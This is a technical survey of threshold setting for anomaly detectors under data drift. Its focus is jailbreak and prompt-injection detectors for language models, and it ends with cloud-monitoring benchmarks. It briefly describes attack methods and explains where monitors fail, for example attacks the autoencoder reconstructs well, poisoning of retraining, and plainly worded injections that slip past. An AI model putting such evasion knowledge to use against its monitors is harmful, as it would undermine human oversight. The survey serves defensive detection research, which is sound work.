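# Setting thresholds for anomaly detectors when the data drift: fixed versus periodically retrained decision boundaries

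## How a reconstruction-error threshold is set, and how drift makes it wrong

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs in a stream that do not resemble a body of reference data. Engineers apply it to failing machines, industrial defects, medical scans and network traffic. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) dates the idea in computer security to about 1980, when James P. Anderson proposed detecting intruders by looking for use at odd hours, unusual frequency of use and unusual volumes of data. A newer application is protecting language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. New kinds of jailbreak keep appearing, and a detector that learns only what ordinary prompts look like needs no examples of them.

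A threshold-based anomaly detector has two parts, a scoring model and a threshold. The scoring model gives each input an anomaly score, which measures how unlike the reference data the input is, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold, so it moves when either part changes. Developers set both parts using data from before deployment. The inputs then change, which is called distribution drift, because users find new uses for a chatbot and attackers find new ways to phrase an attack. An operator can leave the detector as it is (a static detector), choose a new threshold from recent scores (recalibration), or refit the scoring model on newer data (retraining). Which of these helps depends on which inputs' scores have changed.

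### From a prompt to a score

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. It works on vectors, that is, lists of numbers. An encoder g turns an input x of n numbers into a shorter list, the code. A decoder h expands the code into n numbers again, and this second vector, x̂ = h(g(x)), is the reconstruction. The distance between input and reconstruction serves as the anomaly score. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, use the common definition, the mean squared error:

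s(x) = (1/n) · Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

If x is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and the decoder returns (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0, and their mean, the reconstruction error, is about 0.017. Some authors don't divide by n, which only changes the scale of the scores.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the average error on the reference data is small. The code is too short to hold the whole input, so the network can copy the input only by exploiting regularities in the training data. For example, if two of the numbers always rise together, one number in the code can stand for both. An input that breaks this regularity produces a high error. Developers therefore train the network on normal data alone and hope that attacks will break the regularities it has learned.

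A prompt is text, so it must be converted to a vector before an autoencoder can score it. One option is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. *APT-LLM* (2025) uses embeddings of computer process records to detect advanced persistent threats, which are long-running intrusions. It feeds embeddings from BERT and four related small models into autoencoders and uses the squared error as the score. *Semantic-Aware Advanced Persistent Threat Detection Using Autoencoders on LLM-Encoded System Logs* (2026) uses the same approach.

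The vector can also come from the activations that the monitored model's layers compute while processing the prompt. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built such a detector for models that accept images as well as text. At each layer, a linear classifier uses the activation at the last position of the input to estimate the probability that the input is unsafe. They keep the layers whose classifiers are accurate enough and combine the probabilities into a vector, which the autoencoder compresses and reconstructs. The classifiers are trained on safe and openly harmful requests, the autoencoder is trained only on safe ones, and jailbreaks appear only in testing. On average, the layer probabilities for jailbreaks fell between those for safe requests and those for openly harmful ones.

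A reconstruction-error score does not require a decoder network. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) fit a flat subspace to activation-derived vectors from about 1,200 benign prompts, and score a new prompt by the squared length of the part of its vector that lies outside that subspace. This method is closely related to an autoencoder with purely linear layers.

### Choosing the threshold

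Scores have no natural cut-off. The usual remedy is to score a calibration set, a collection of presumed normal inputs, and to take a high quantile of the results. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write it this way for a calibration set C and a false-positive budget α:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C }

With α = 0.01, the threshold τ is the 99th percentile of the calibration scores. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), which studies attacks on connected-vehicle networks, uses this percentile, while Farzam and colleagues use the 95th.

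The calibration set should be separate from the training set. A network usually rebuilds the examples it trained on better than fresh ones, so a quantile of training errors tends to be too low. The vehicle-network detector nevertheless takes its percentile from the training data. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a stricter procedure. The procedure holds out m normal examples, counts the number k of them that score at least as high as the new input, computes p = (k + 1)/(m + 1), and raises an alarm when p is at most α. A normal input then sets off an alarm with probability at most α, whatever the scoring model. This guarantee requires only that the new input and the calibration inputs be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but drift violates this condition.

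Suppose, for illustration, that benign prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2, and jailbreaks have normally distributed scores with mean 1.9 and standard deviation 0.3. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the benign scores is 1.0 + 2.326 × 0.2, or 1.465. The false positive rate, the share of benign prompts that raise an alarm, is 1% by construction. The threshold is 1.45 standard deviations below the jailbreak mean, so the false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks that raise no alarm, is about 7%. Because the threshold is set using only benign scores, this method controls the false positive rate but not the false negative rate.

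Whether 1% is a tolerable rate depends on how rare attacks are. Among a million benign prompts and 1,000 jailbreaks, this detector catches 926 jailbreaks and raises 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve is real. In general, if attacks make up a share π of the inputs, the share of alarms that are real, known as precision, is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where FPR is the false positive rate and TPR, the true positive rate, is one minus the false negative rate. When π is tiny, the term with FPR dominates. Axelsson worked this out for a small computer site that logs a million audit records a day, twenty of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of its alarms were real.

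The problem also affects AI systems. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs of attack in the record of an agent's tool calls. An agent is a language model that operates mail clients, payment services and other software. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless session 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. For the same reason, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures detection at false positive rates as low as 0.1%.

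### When the scores move

Suppose the benign scores drift because users start to paste in contracts or write in a language that the reference data barely covered, and the benign mean rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean and is now 1.33 above it. The false positive rate rises from 1% to about 9%, or from 10,000 to 92,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. A shift of one standard deviation has this large an effect because the threshold was in the thin tail of the distribution and the thick part has moved towards it. Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) warned in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, a review of false-alarm research, that a slightly mistuned threshold can cause either a flood of false alarms or routine misses.

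Recalibrating on the new benign scores raises the threshold to 1.665 and returns the false positive rate to 1%. The attack scores haven't changed, so the new threshold is only 0.78 standard deviations below their mean, and the miss rate rises from 7% to about 22%. The drift has narrowed the gap between the benign and attack means from 0.9 to 0.7. Changing the threshold doesn't widen that gap, so it can reduce false alarms only by increasing misses, and vice versa.

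The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose both means fall by 0.2, to 0.8 for benign prompts and 1.7 for attacks, perhaps because a new embedding model produces vectors that are easier to compress. The old threshold now misses about 22% of attacks, while false alarms nearly vanish. Recalibration fixes this. The means are still 0.9 apart, so a threshold of 1.265 restores both the 1% false positive rate and the 7% miss rate.

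Drift can also change the attacks but not the benign prompts. If attackers switch to a technique whose scores average 1.5, the detector misses 45% of those attacks. Recalibrating on benign scores gives the same threshold, 1.465, so the miss rate stays the same.

The table applies each case to the same stream of a million benign prompts and 1,000 attacks.

| Situation | Threshold | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
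|---|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 1.465 | 10,000 | 926 | 8.5% |
| Benign mean rises to 1.2, threshold fixed | 1.465 | 92,000 | 926 | 1.0% |
| Benign mean rises to 1.2, recalibrated | 1.665 | 10,000 | 783 | 7.3% |
| Both means fall by 0.2, threshold fixed | 1.465 | 440 | 783 | 64% |
| Both means fall by 0.2, recalibrated | 1.265 | 10,000 | 926 | 8.5% |
| Attack mean falls to 1.5, fixed or recalibrated | 1.465 | 10,000 | 546 | 5.2% |

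The alarms are most reliable, at 64%, when the detector misses three times as many attacks as it did at deployment. An operator who judged the detector by the share of its alarms that were real attacks would conclude that it had improved.

Real scores are less tidy than bell curves, but the trade-off between false alarms and misses still occurs. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's activations or gradients (none of them an autoencoder) on four chat models. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users. For one detector, MTK, the false positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. Recalibrating on real-user prompts brought the rate back near 5% but lowered detection. For GradSafe, a detector that compares gradients,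 average detection across twelve families of jailbreak fell from 75% to 35% on Mistral-7B. The change here is between datasets rather than over time, but both kinds of change affect a threshold in the same way.

Jailbreaks of one family often resemble each other closely, so their scores form clusters that the bell curves don't show, and a whole cluster can cross the threshold at once. In the same experiments, on the model Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of one family of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

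### What can drift

DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software library for checking data, distinguishes three statistical kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the correct label for each input stays the same. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change. In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes, for example when a company starts counting a type of request it used to allow as an attack. Under label shift, if attacks become ten times rarer but otherwise look the same, both of the detector's error rates stay the same while its precision falls sharply.

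The best remedy for drift depends on which part of the system has changed. New benign uses are the most common cause, and they seldom shift all benign scores together. Suppose that in the worked example a tenth of benign prompts come from a new use with a mean score of 1.6, while the rest keep a mean of 1.0. The overall false positive rate is then 8.4%, close to the earlier case, but nearly all the false alarms fall on the new users, who have three quarters of their prompts flagged. Recalibrating to an overall rate of 1% raises the threshold to about 1.86, and the detector then misses 44% of attacks. Moving the threshold is therefore a poor remedy when only one group is unfamiliar. Retraining could teach the network to reconstruct the new prompts, which would lower their scores without changing the threshold for everyone else, provided that attacks do not also become easier to reconstruct.

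New attacks are a separate matter, since the benign scores carry no trace of them.

Upgrading the embedding model, or the language model whose activations the detector reads, can also make the old threshold wrong, because it changes the vector of every prompt and so the scale on which the threshold was set. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector that reads the hidden states of models handling text and images, keeps its other settings constant across models in one test but calibrates a separate threshold for each model and each type of input. For SmolVLM2 on text, no threshold met the limit on false positives, so recalibrating after an upgrade can fail to produce an acceptable threshold.

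Abbasi and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem in agents that acquire new tools. Some of their detectors represent every unfamiliar tool with the same "unknown" symbol. That symbol never occurs in the training data, so training never adjusts the numbers that represent it. The detectors' ranking reversed when the share of familiar tools fell below about 50%. Hiding some tool names during training largely removed the reversal.

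### Attacks that the autoencoder rebuilds well

The calculations above assume that attacks get high scores, but training doesn't guarantee this. The ordinary training objective reduces the error on normal data and has no term to raise it where training data are scarce. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls the result outlier reconstruction, meaning that the region of low error extends beyond the training data.

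Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct an input perfectly however far it lies from the training data. The autoencoder in effect projects each input onto a flat surface, so any input already on that surface comes back unchanged. If every normal example is a pair of equal numbers between 1 and 3, an autoencoder with a one-number code learns the diagonal line and reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly. Networks with ReLU activations are not linear overall, but towards the edge of the training data their units stop switching on and off, and beyond that they can behave as if they were linear.

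The two authors then trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched its code space. They found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of only 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The regions of code space that produced such images depended on the random starting point of training, and some disappeared after one pass through the data and came back after the next. If the network is retrained, tests of the old version may therefore be of little use for finding the new version's blind spots.

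*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same digits and gives a geometric explanation. A network that can rebuild 4, 5 and 7 may also rebuild mixtures of their features, and a handwritten 1 is close to such a mixture, so it passes as normal. If the code is too small, the network keeps what the normal groups have in common but drops what is particular to each, so normal inputs get high error scores. Anomalies can even score lower than normal inputs. A variational autoencoder, which constrains its codes, rebuilt strongly blurred photographs more accurately than clean ones (37.0 against 27.6 decibels, where higher is better), because a blurred image has less detail to lose.

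These experiments used images, and prompts may behave differently, but the mechanism doesn't depend on pixels. A jailbreak could score low if each of its features is common in benign prompts, such as a fictional setting and a polite request for steps. If it scores below the benign average, a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag about half of ordinary traffic.

### Four policies and what they need

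Leaving the model and threshold fixed requires the least data and labelling. The detector needs one training set and one calibration set, both presumed benign, and can then run without labels. The operator will still need some labelled traffic to check whether it continues to work.

Recalibration needs a steady supply of recent scores from prompts presumed benign, but no labelled attacks. The simplest source is raw traffic, which contains some attacks. If one in a hundred prompts in the worked example's calibration set is an unnoticed jailbreak, the 99th percentile rises from 1.465 to about 1.59, and the miss rate rises from 7% to 15%.

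Retraining on a schedule, weekly or monthly, requires more data. The operator needs enough recent benign data to fit the network and a separate recent calibration set, because a new network scores inputs on a new scale and the old threshold does not carry over. Attacks left in the training data do more harm than attacks left in the calibration data. Several studies that Bouman and Heskes review found that autoencoders readily learn to reconstruct anomalies they have trained on. A classifier that separates benign prompts from jailbreaks instead needs labels for both. If people cannot supply labels every week, the previous version of the detector can. *JailbreaksOverTime* compares this practice, known as self-labelling, with the use of real labels. A detector that measures the distance to stored examples is easier to update, as DataEval points out, because the operator only has to add examples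 to the index. Any policy that learns from recent inputs is also open to poisoning, in which attackers plant data to bias the update in their favour.

The last policy is to retrain only when a test detects drift. This saves computation and labelling in quiet periods but adds a component that can fail. DataEval's autoencoder-based test compares the mean reconstruction error of a recent batch with the mean on the reference data. It caps the effective sample size at 75 so that trivial differences in large batches do not trigger it. With this cap, a shift of roughly 0.2 standard deviations is enough to trigger the test. In the worked example, that is a rise of 0.04 in the benign mean, when the false positive rate is still only 1.7%, so the test would catch the first kind of drift early. But it detects only increases in error, so it would miss the case in which both means fall. It would also miss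 a new jailbreak technique, because at one attack per thousand prompts, a drop in the attack mean from 1.9 to 1.5 moves the batch mean by only 0.0004. The operator would need labelled attacks to detect that drop.

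## Jailbreak detectors trained only on safe prompts

Several research groups have trained detectors mainly or entirely on safe prompts. One of the best-scoring is Learning to Detect, which Liang and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in January 2026. Its main results measure how well it ranks attacks above safe inputs. An operator also needs to know whether a given threshold will still work when the safe inputs change, and the evidence on that is much less encouraging.

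### Learning to Detect

This is the detector from the previous section whose autoencoder, the Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder, reconstructs the layer classifiers' estimates that an input is unsafe. Neither the classifiers nor the autoencoder needs much data. Liang and colleagues trained the classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and harmful requests. The safe requests came from GQA, a set of questions about images, and the harmful ones from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. An image generator supplied a picture for each request. The researchers kept every layer whose classifier was at least 90% accurate on another 100 pairs, which happened as early as the fourth layer. They then trained the autoencoder on 320 safe inputs. Fitting the classifiers took 12 seconds and fitting the autoencoder took 2, so computing time would not prevent daily retraining.

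The test covered three models that read text and images: LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. The safe inputs were 400 items from MM-Vet2, a general test of such models. The attacks came from six methods that were new to the detector. FC-Attack draws the harmful request as a flowchart, JOOD distorts the input into an unfamiliar form, and HADES builds the harmful content into an image. MML encrypts the request and has the model decode it by combining the text and image. VAJM and UMK use the model's gradients to compute small changes to an image, and UMK also adds an optimised text prefix.

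The average AUROC over the six attacks was 0.982 on LLaVA, 0.984 on Qwen and 0.971 on CogVLM. The lowest single result was 0.880, for MML on CogVLM. The best competing detector averaged 0.823, 0.941 and 0.829 on the same models. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a simple rule that flagged any input with an unusually high probability at some layer, the average AUROC fell to between 0.857 and 0.875. Attacks and safe inputs overlap heavily at each single layer, but the combination across layers distinguishes them.

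### AUROC and the fixed threshold

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one moves the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each step. The area under it equals the probability, mentioned earlier, that a random attack a outscores a random benign input b, with ties counting half:

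AUROC = P(s(a) > s(b)) + ½ · P(s(a) = s(b))

AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, even if this pushes every benign input over the threshold.

AUROC can stay high while drift increases the errors made at a fixed threshold, as the bell curves in the previous section show. Their AUROC is 0.994 at deployment. If both means fall by 0.2, AUROC is unchanged, but the fixed threshold misses 22% of attacks instead of 7%. If instead the benign mean rises from 1.0 to 1.2, false alarms increase ninefold, but AUROC falls only to 0.974, which most papers would report as excellent.

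AUROC also gives weight to false positive rates that no operator would accept. Suppose every attack of some kind scores just below the top 3.5% of safe inputs. The AUROC is then 0.965, but a threshold that flags fewer than 3.5% of safe inputs catches none of these attacks. The results for MML attacks were similar. On LLaVA the AUROC was 0.9645, but at a false positive rate of 1% the detector caught no MML attacks on LLaVA or the other two models. At the same false positive rate, the detection rate averaged over all six attacks was 49% on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen and 72% on CogVLM.

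Tehabsim and colleagues found the same gap in detectors for text-only models. On Llama-3, the detector MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 against the SAA family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them with a threshold set for 5% false positives. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, none of the detectors that read a model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although the best average AUROC was 0.962. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, draw the same distinction for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process. The best detector in their experiments varied by test set.

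Liang and colleagues set a fixed threshold in an appendix. They scored about 100 further items from MM-Vet2 and took the 90th percentile, which was 0.253 for LLaVA, 0.335 for Qwen and 0.207 for CogVLM. By design, this flags about a tenth of safe inputs. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of attacks caught. The score for MML on LLaVA was 0.955. A detector that caught every attack and flagged a tenth of an equal number of safe inputs would score 0.952, so the detector catches almost all MML attacks at a 10% false positive rate, though it missed them at 1%. A 10% rate is far too high for a public chatbot, but it might be acceptable for choosing which prompts get a second check that uses more compute.

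A hundred items is also a small calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that a threshold set for 5% false positives on 200 prompts can produce about 9% by chance, even without drift. By the same reasoning, the true false positive rate of a threshold set at the 90th percentile of 100 items could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%.

More important for drift, the calibration items and the safe test items both came from MM-Vet2. The autoencoder had been trained on GQA, so choosing the threshold on MM-Vet2 in effect recalibrated the detector after one change in benign traffic. The experiment had no third benign dataset to test whether the recalibrated threshold would still work after another change.

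### When unfamiliar means harmless

JailDAM, an earlier detector for models that read text and images, shows how changing the source of benign inputs can affect a detector. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed it to work without access to the protected model's internals. They used GPT-4o to turn written content policies into 40 unsafe concepts for each category of harm. They then converted these concepts into a bank of vectors with CLIP, a model that produces comparable embeddings for text and images. JailDAM measures how strongly an input resembles each concept, and an autoencoder trained on safe inputs reconstructs the resulting list of similarities.

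JailDAM also updates itself while running. When an input triggers the update, the detector replaces its least-used concept with a vector representing whatever the stored concepts fail to explain in that input. This raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average. However, the threshold is set in advance and stays fixed while the autoencoder's input vectors keep changing. The update changes only the stored unsafe concepts and does not retrain the autoencoder's model of benign inputs.

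On the JailDAM test, Nian and colleagues reported an overall AUROC of 0.955, with MM-Vet as the only source of benign inputs. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, showed that this test is easy. They took activations from a middle layer of LLaVA for 414 benign inputs and scored each new input by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the centre of the benign examples adjusted for how widely they spread in each direction. This textbook method reached an AUROC of 0.994. MM-Vet and the attack datasets differ so plainly that a high AUROC here is weak evidence that a detector detects malice. Learning to Detect draws its safe inputs from the successor of MM-Vet and most of its harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, one of the attack datasets in the JailDAM test. The same doubt applies to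 its results, although Hua and colleagues did not include Learning to Detect in their comparison.

JailDAM's autoencoder was trained on 80% of MM-Vet and tested twice. In the first test, the benign inputs were the other 20% of MM-Vet, and the detector had an AUROC of 0.913 and a precision of 0.949. The second test added benign inputs from two sources the detector had not seen, VQA-RAD (questions about medical scans) and Alpaca (text-only instructions). AUROC fell to 0.706 and precision to 0.569, though the detector still caught 95% of attacks.

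Some of the fall in precision would have happened anyway, because adding benign inputs to a test adds opportunities for false alarms. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of attacks, so its fall is better evidence. It fell because the average question about a medical scan looked more anomalous than the average attack. Mean reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar benign inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions. Recalibrating on medical traffic would not help, because a threshold high enough to pass the medical questions would also pass most of the attacks. The text-only instructions had low errors, however, so an unfamiliar source does not always raise scores.

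For their main comparison, Hua and colleagues built a harder benchmark whose test data came from different sources than the training data. The benign training inputs came from Alpaca, MM-Vet and OpenAssistant. The 1,000 benign test inputs came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous; FigTxt, a text dataset; and VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs. The 900 malicious test inputs included an attack type held out of training. JailDAM flagged 27.1% of the benign test inputs and caught 70.6% of the attacks.

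### Measuring the distance to known attacks as well

The remedy that Hua and colleagues propose is to compare each input with examples of both kinds:

s(x) = distance from x to benign examples − distance from x to malicious examples

Both versions of the method take activations from a middle layer of the protected model and compress them to 256 numbers with a small trained network. MCD uses the Mahalanobis distances to the nearest benign dataset and the nearest malicious one. KCD uses the distances to the 50th-nearest benign example and the 50th-nearest malicious one. A question about a scan is far from everything in the training data, so the two distances largely cancel and the score stays moderate. A jailbreak that resembles earlier ones is close to the malicious examples and scores high.

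The same idea also improved JailDAM itself. Training a second autoencoder on malicious data and subtracting its error from that of the first raised AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. At the chosen thresholds, the detection rate rose from 70.6% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%. KCD and MCD did better in some cases. On LLaVA's best layer, KCD flagged 10.1% of benign inputs and caught 94.1% of attacks. On Qwen, false positive rates for the two methods ranged from 17.8% to 25.2%. Even with these improvements, all of these false positive rates would be unworkable on ordinary traffic.

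The results also varied with the random starting point of training. Over 20 runs, KCD's rate of 10.1% had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points, and the best run had a rate of 1.7%. Hua and colleagues attribute this variation to the compressing network, which has about a million parameters but only 2,000 training examples. If an operator retrains every week, the false positive rate could double or halve from one version to the next with no change in the traffic, unless each new version gets its own threshold.

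The paper chooses thresholds on a held-out part of the training data to maximise a mix of accuracy and F1. For real deployments, it suggests calibrating to a false positive rate below 1%. An AUROC near 0.99 doesn't guarantee high detection at that rate, although the paper argues that it implies this. If all attacks scored just below the top 1% of benign inputs, AUROC would be 0.99, but a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch none of them. The MML results show that a real family of attacks can come close to this. A threshold calibrated on familiar benign sources would also face the problem that the paper documents.

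Comparing inputs with known attacks works less well when the attacks change. On SafeMTData, a set of attacks that begin innocently and escalate over several turns, KCD and MCD failed completely when they had no examples of this attack type. With five to ten examples, detection improved sharply and performance on the older data held up. The contrastive score therefore reduces the problem with new benign prompts but partly restores the dependence on labelled attacks that safe-only training was meant to remove, although a handful of labels may be enough.

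Adding examples of a new attack can also weaken detection of older ones. MTK compares prompts with a bank of benign and malicious references, and Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious references with prompts resembling SAA attacks. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 44% to 32%, and the average for the other families fell from 47% to about 10%. They recalibrated the threshold each time, so a retrained detector can have the correct false positive rate and still miss most of the older attacks it used to catch.

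### A cut-off from a mixture model

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, set a threshold in a different way. Their target is prompt injection in emails that an AI assistant reads. The word "drift" in the title has nothing to do with change over time. It refers to the difference between a prompt x and a clean counterpart x′, measured from their embeddings f(x) and f(x′):

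drift(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a prompt that means the same as its clean counterpart has a drift near 0. The method is "zero-shot" only after one round of fine-tuning, which trains the embedding model on labelled pairs. Some pairs contain two clean prompts, and others contain an injected prompt and its clean version. The method therefore isn't strictly a safe-only detector, but it chooses its cut-off without labels.

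To do so, it fits a mixture of two bell curves to the drift scores and treats the curve with the lower mean as the clean prompts and the other as the injected ones. The cut-off starts at the score where the two curves, each weighted by its share of the data, have equal height. A search then adjusts the cut-off to keep the estimated false positive rate under 3% and to flag about half of all pairs.

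On 51,603 test pairs, half of them clean, the four embedding models flagged between 1.7% and 5.5% of clean pairs and caught between 82% and 95% of injections. Only Llama 3 exceeded the 3% cap, at 5.5%. The cap applies to the fitted curve for clean prompts, which real clean prompts may not follow.

Flagging half of all pairs makes sense only if about half of the traffic is hostile. In the earlier stream of a million benign prompts and 1,000 attacks, the method's average false positive rate of 2.93% would produce about 29,000 false alarms, alongside about 910 real ones. The equal-height rule is just as sensitive to the mix. For the previous section's bell curves, it gives a cut-off of 1.39 when attacks and benign prompts are equally common. With one attack per thousand prompts it gives 1.77, at which the detector misses a third of attacks. An operator could recalibrate without labels by refitting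 the mixture to each week's scores, but when attacks are this rare, the second curve would probably fit some unusual group of benign prompts instead.

The method also assumes access to clean counterparts, which Sekar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write in advance. A live system would need a source of them for every incoming email. Some of the published counterparts still contain the attacker's request, such as an instruction to email the word "confirmation" to a given address, with only the odd formatting removed. With pairs like these, the detector learns to detect the formatting, so an attacker who writes plainly might produce little drift.

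### How many new benign prompts raise alarms

Other groups have found that detectors have the most trouble with benign prompts that resemble attacks in topic or form. *SelfGuard* (2026), which presents a rival detector for text and images, reports that JailDAM flagged 34% of harmless role-play prompts. The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which uses changes in a model's uncertainty from layer to layer, separated harmful prompts well from routine requests but less well from the benign prompts in JailbreakBench. One of those benign prompts asks for an email that requests a user's login credentials, so part of the problem is deciding what counts as benign. The paper that introduced MTK, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), gives a clearer example of a harmless question that triggers safeguards: "What is Harry Potter's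 criminal history?"

| Detector | Benign prompts | False positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | XSTest, FigTxt, VizWiz | 27.1% | Hua and colleagues |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder | XSTest, FigTxt, VizWiz | 24.4% | Hua and colleagues |
| KCD, best layer of LLaVA | XSTest, FigTxt, VizWiz | 10.1% | Hua and colleagues |
| JailDAM | Role-play | 34.0% | *SelfGuard* |
| SelfGuard | Role-play | 6.9% | *SelfGuard* |
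| SelfGuard | Safety-sensitive wording | 18.4% | *SelfGuard* |
| GradSafe, set for 5% on curated prompts | Real chats (ToxicChat) | 7.8% to 30.4% | Tehabsim and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since each study set its thresholds differently, and both measurements of JailDAM come from the developers of competing detectors. Several of the benign sets are also deliberately difficult. The ToxicChat row is the closest to ordinary use, but its results are no better than the rest. To check whether their small calibration set caused the false positives, Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of real chats. The false positive rate was lower, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Thresholds also transferred better between two collections of real chats than from curated prompts to either collection.

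All of these experiments swap one dataset for another in a single step, whereas real traffic usually changes only in part. If 5% of prompts came from new sources on which a detector had JailDAM's 27% false positive rate, and the rate on the rest stayed at 1%, the overall rate would be 2.3%, which would be annoying but would not make the detector unusable. How long a threshold lasts depends on how quickly the share of new prompts grows, which none of these studies measured. They also didn't retrain a detector on one month's benign prompts and test it on the next month's, or let benign prompts and attacks change together. Those tests require dated prompts, like the ten months of them in *JailbreaksOverTime*.

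## Fixed thresholds in cloud and factory monitoring

Cloud monitoring data carry timestamps, so researchers can set a threshold on earlier data and test it on later data. Islam and Miranskyy (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, using four datasets of telemetry (measurements, such as response times and error counts, that servers send to a monitoring system). They never recalibrated or retrained a detector after deployment, so their results show how static detectors fail but not whether updating them would have helped.

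### Why the threshold must come from earlier data

Islam and Miranskyy trained on the first 70% of each time series and tested on the last 30%. They chose thresholds using a tenth of the training data, so the test data did not influence the thresholds.

Many studies instead choose the threshold that gives the best result on the labelled test set. An operator cannot do this, because future faults have no labels yet. The practice also hides the damage that drift does. If normal scores rise between training and testing, a threshold tuned on the test data rises with them, and the published result looks as good as it would without drift.

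*The Threshold Paradox* (Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi, 2026) measured how much this practice overstates a detector's performance on MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs of manufactured objects. Dinomaly, a reconstruction-based detector, had an accuracy of 0.98 with a threshold tuned on the test labels and 0.79 with one taken from normal training images. It still caught nearly every defect, so the drop in accuracy came from false alarms. These resulted from the gap, mentioned earlier, between a detector's scores on training data and on fresh normal data, rather than from drift.

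Tuning on labelled defects also fails when a new kind of defect appears. When Cools and colleagues left two variants of surface damage out of the tuning data for tiles, the detector missed 28 of 30 defects that it had caught with those variants included. A threshold tuned on known jailbreaks would have the same weakness.

### The cloud benchmark

In two of the four collections, each series tracks a single measurement over time. The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark has 58 such series, from server load to New York taxi demand, and Microsoft's collection has 67 from its online services. Exathlon has 2,283 measurements at each point in time, taken from large data-processing jobs with deliberately injected faults. The IBM Console dataset comes from a live cloud platform and has more than 117,000 measurements every five minutes for four and a half months.

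The four neural detectors (GRU, TCN, Transformer and TSMixer) are autoencoders that differ in how they process sequences. The fifth, Isolation Forest, splits the data at random instead of reconstructing it, and gives a high score to points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest.

All five detectors share a further step, which compares recent scores with a longer history:

L = 1 − Q((m − μ) / σ)

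Here m is the mean score over a short recent window, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over a long window, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The detector raises an alarm when L passes the threshold. A threshold of 0.9965, for example, requires the recent mean to be 2.7 standard deviations above the long-run mean. Islam and Miranskyy chose the threshold and the two window lengths that scored best on the validation data, so the method needs some labelled past faults.

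The reported results use Numenta's scale, where a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. False alarms subtract points, and the score has no lower limit. The table gives scores for the seven Exathlon workloads whose test data contained faults and for three versions of the IBM data.

| Test data | Four neural detectors | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Exathlon app1 | −295 to −39 | 98 |
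| Exathlon app2 | 16 to 73 | 52 |
| Exathlon app5 | 48 to 63 | 0 |
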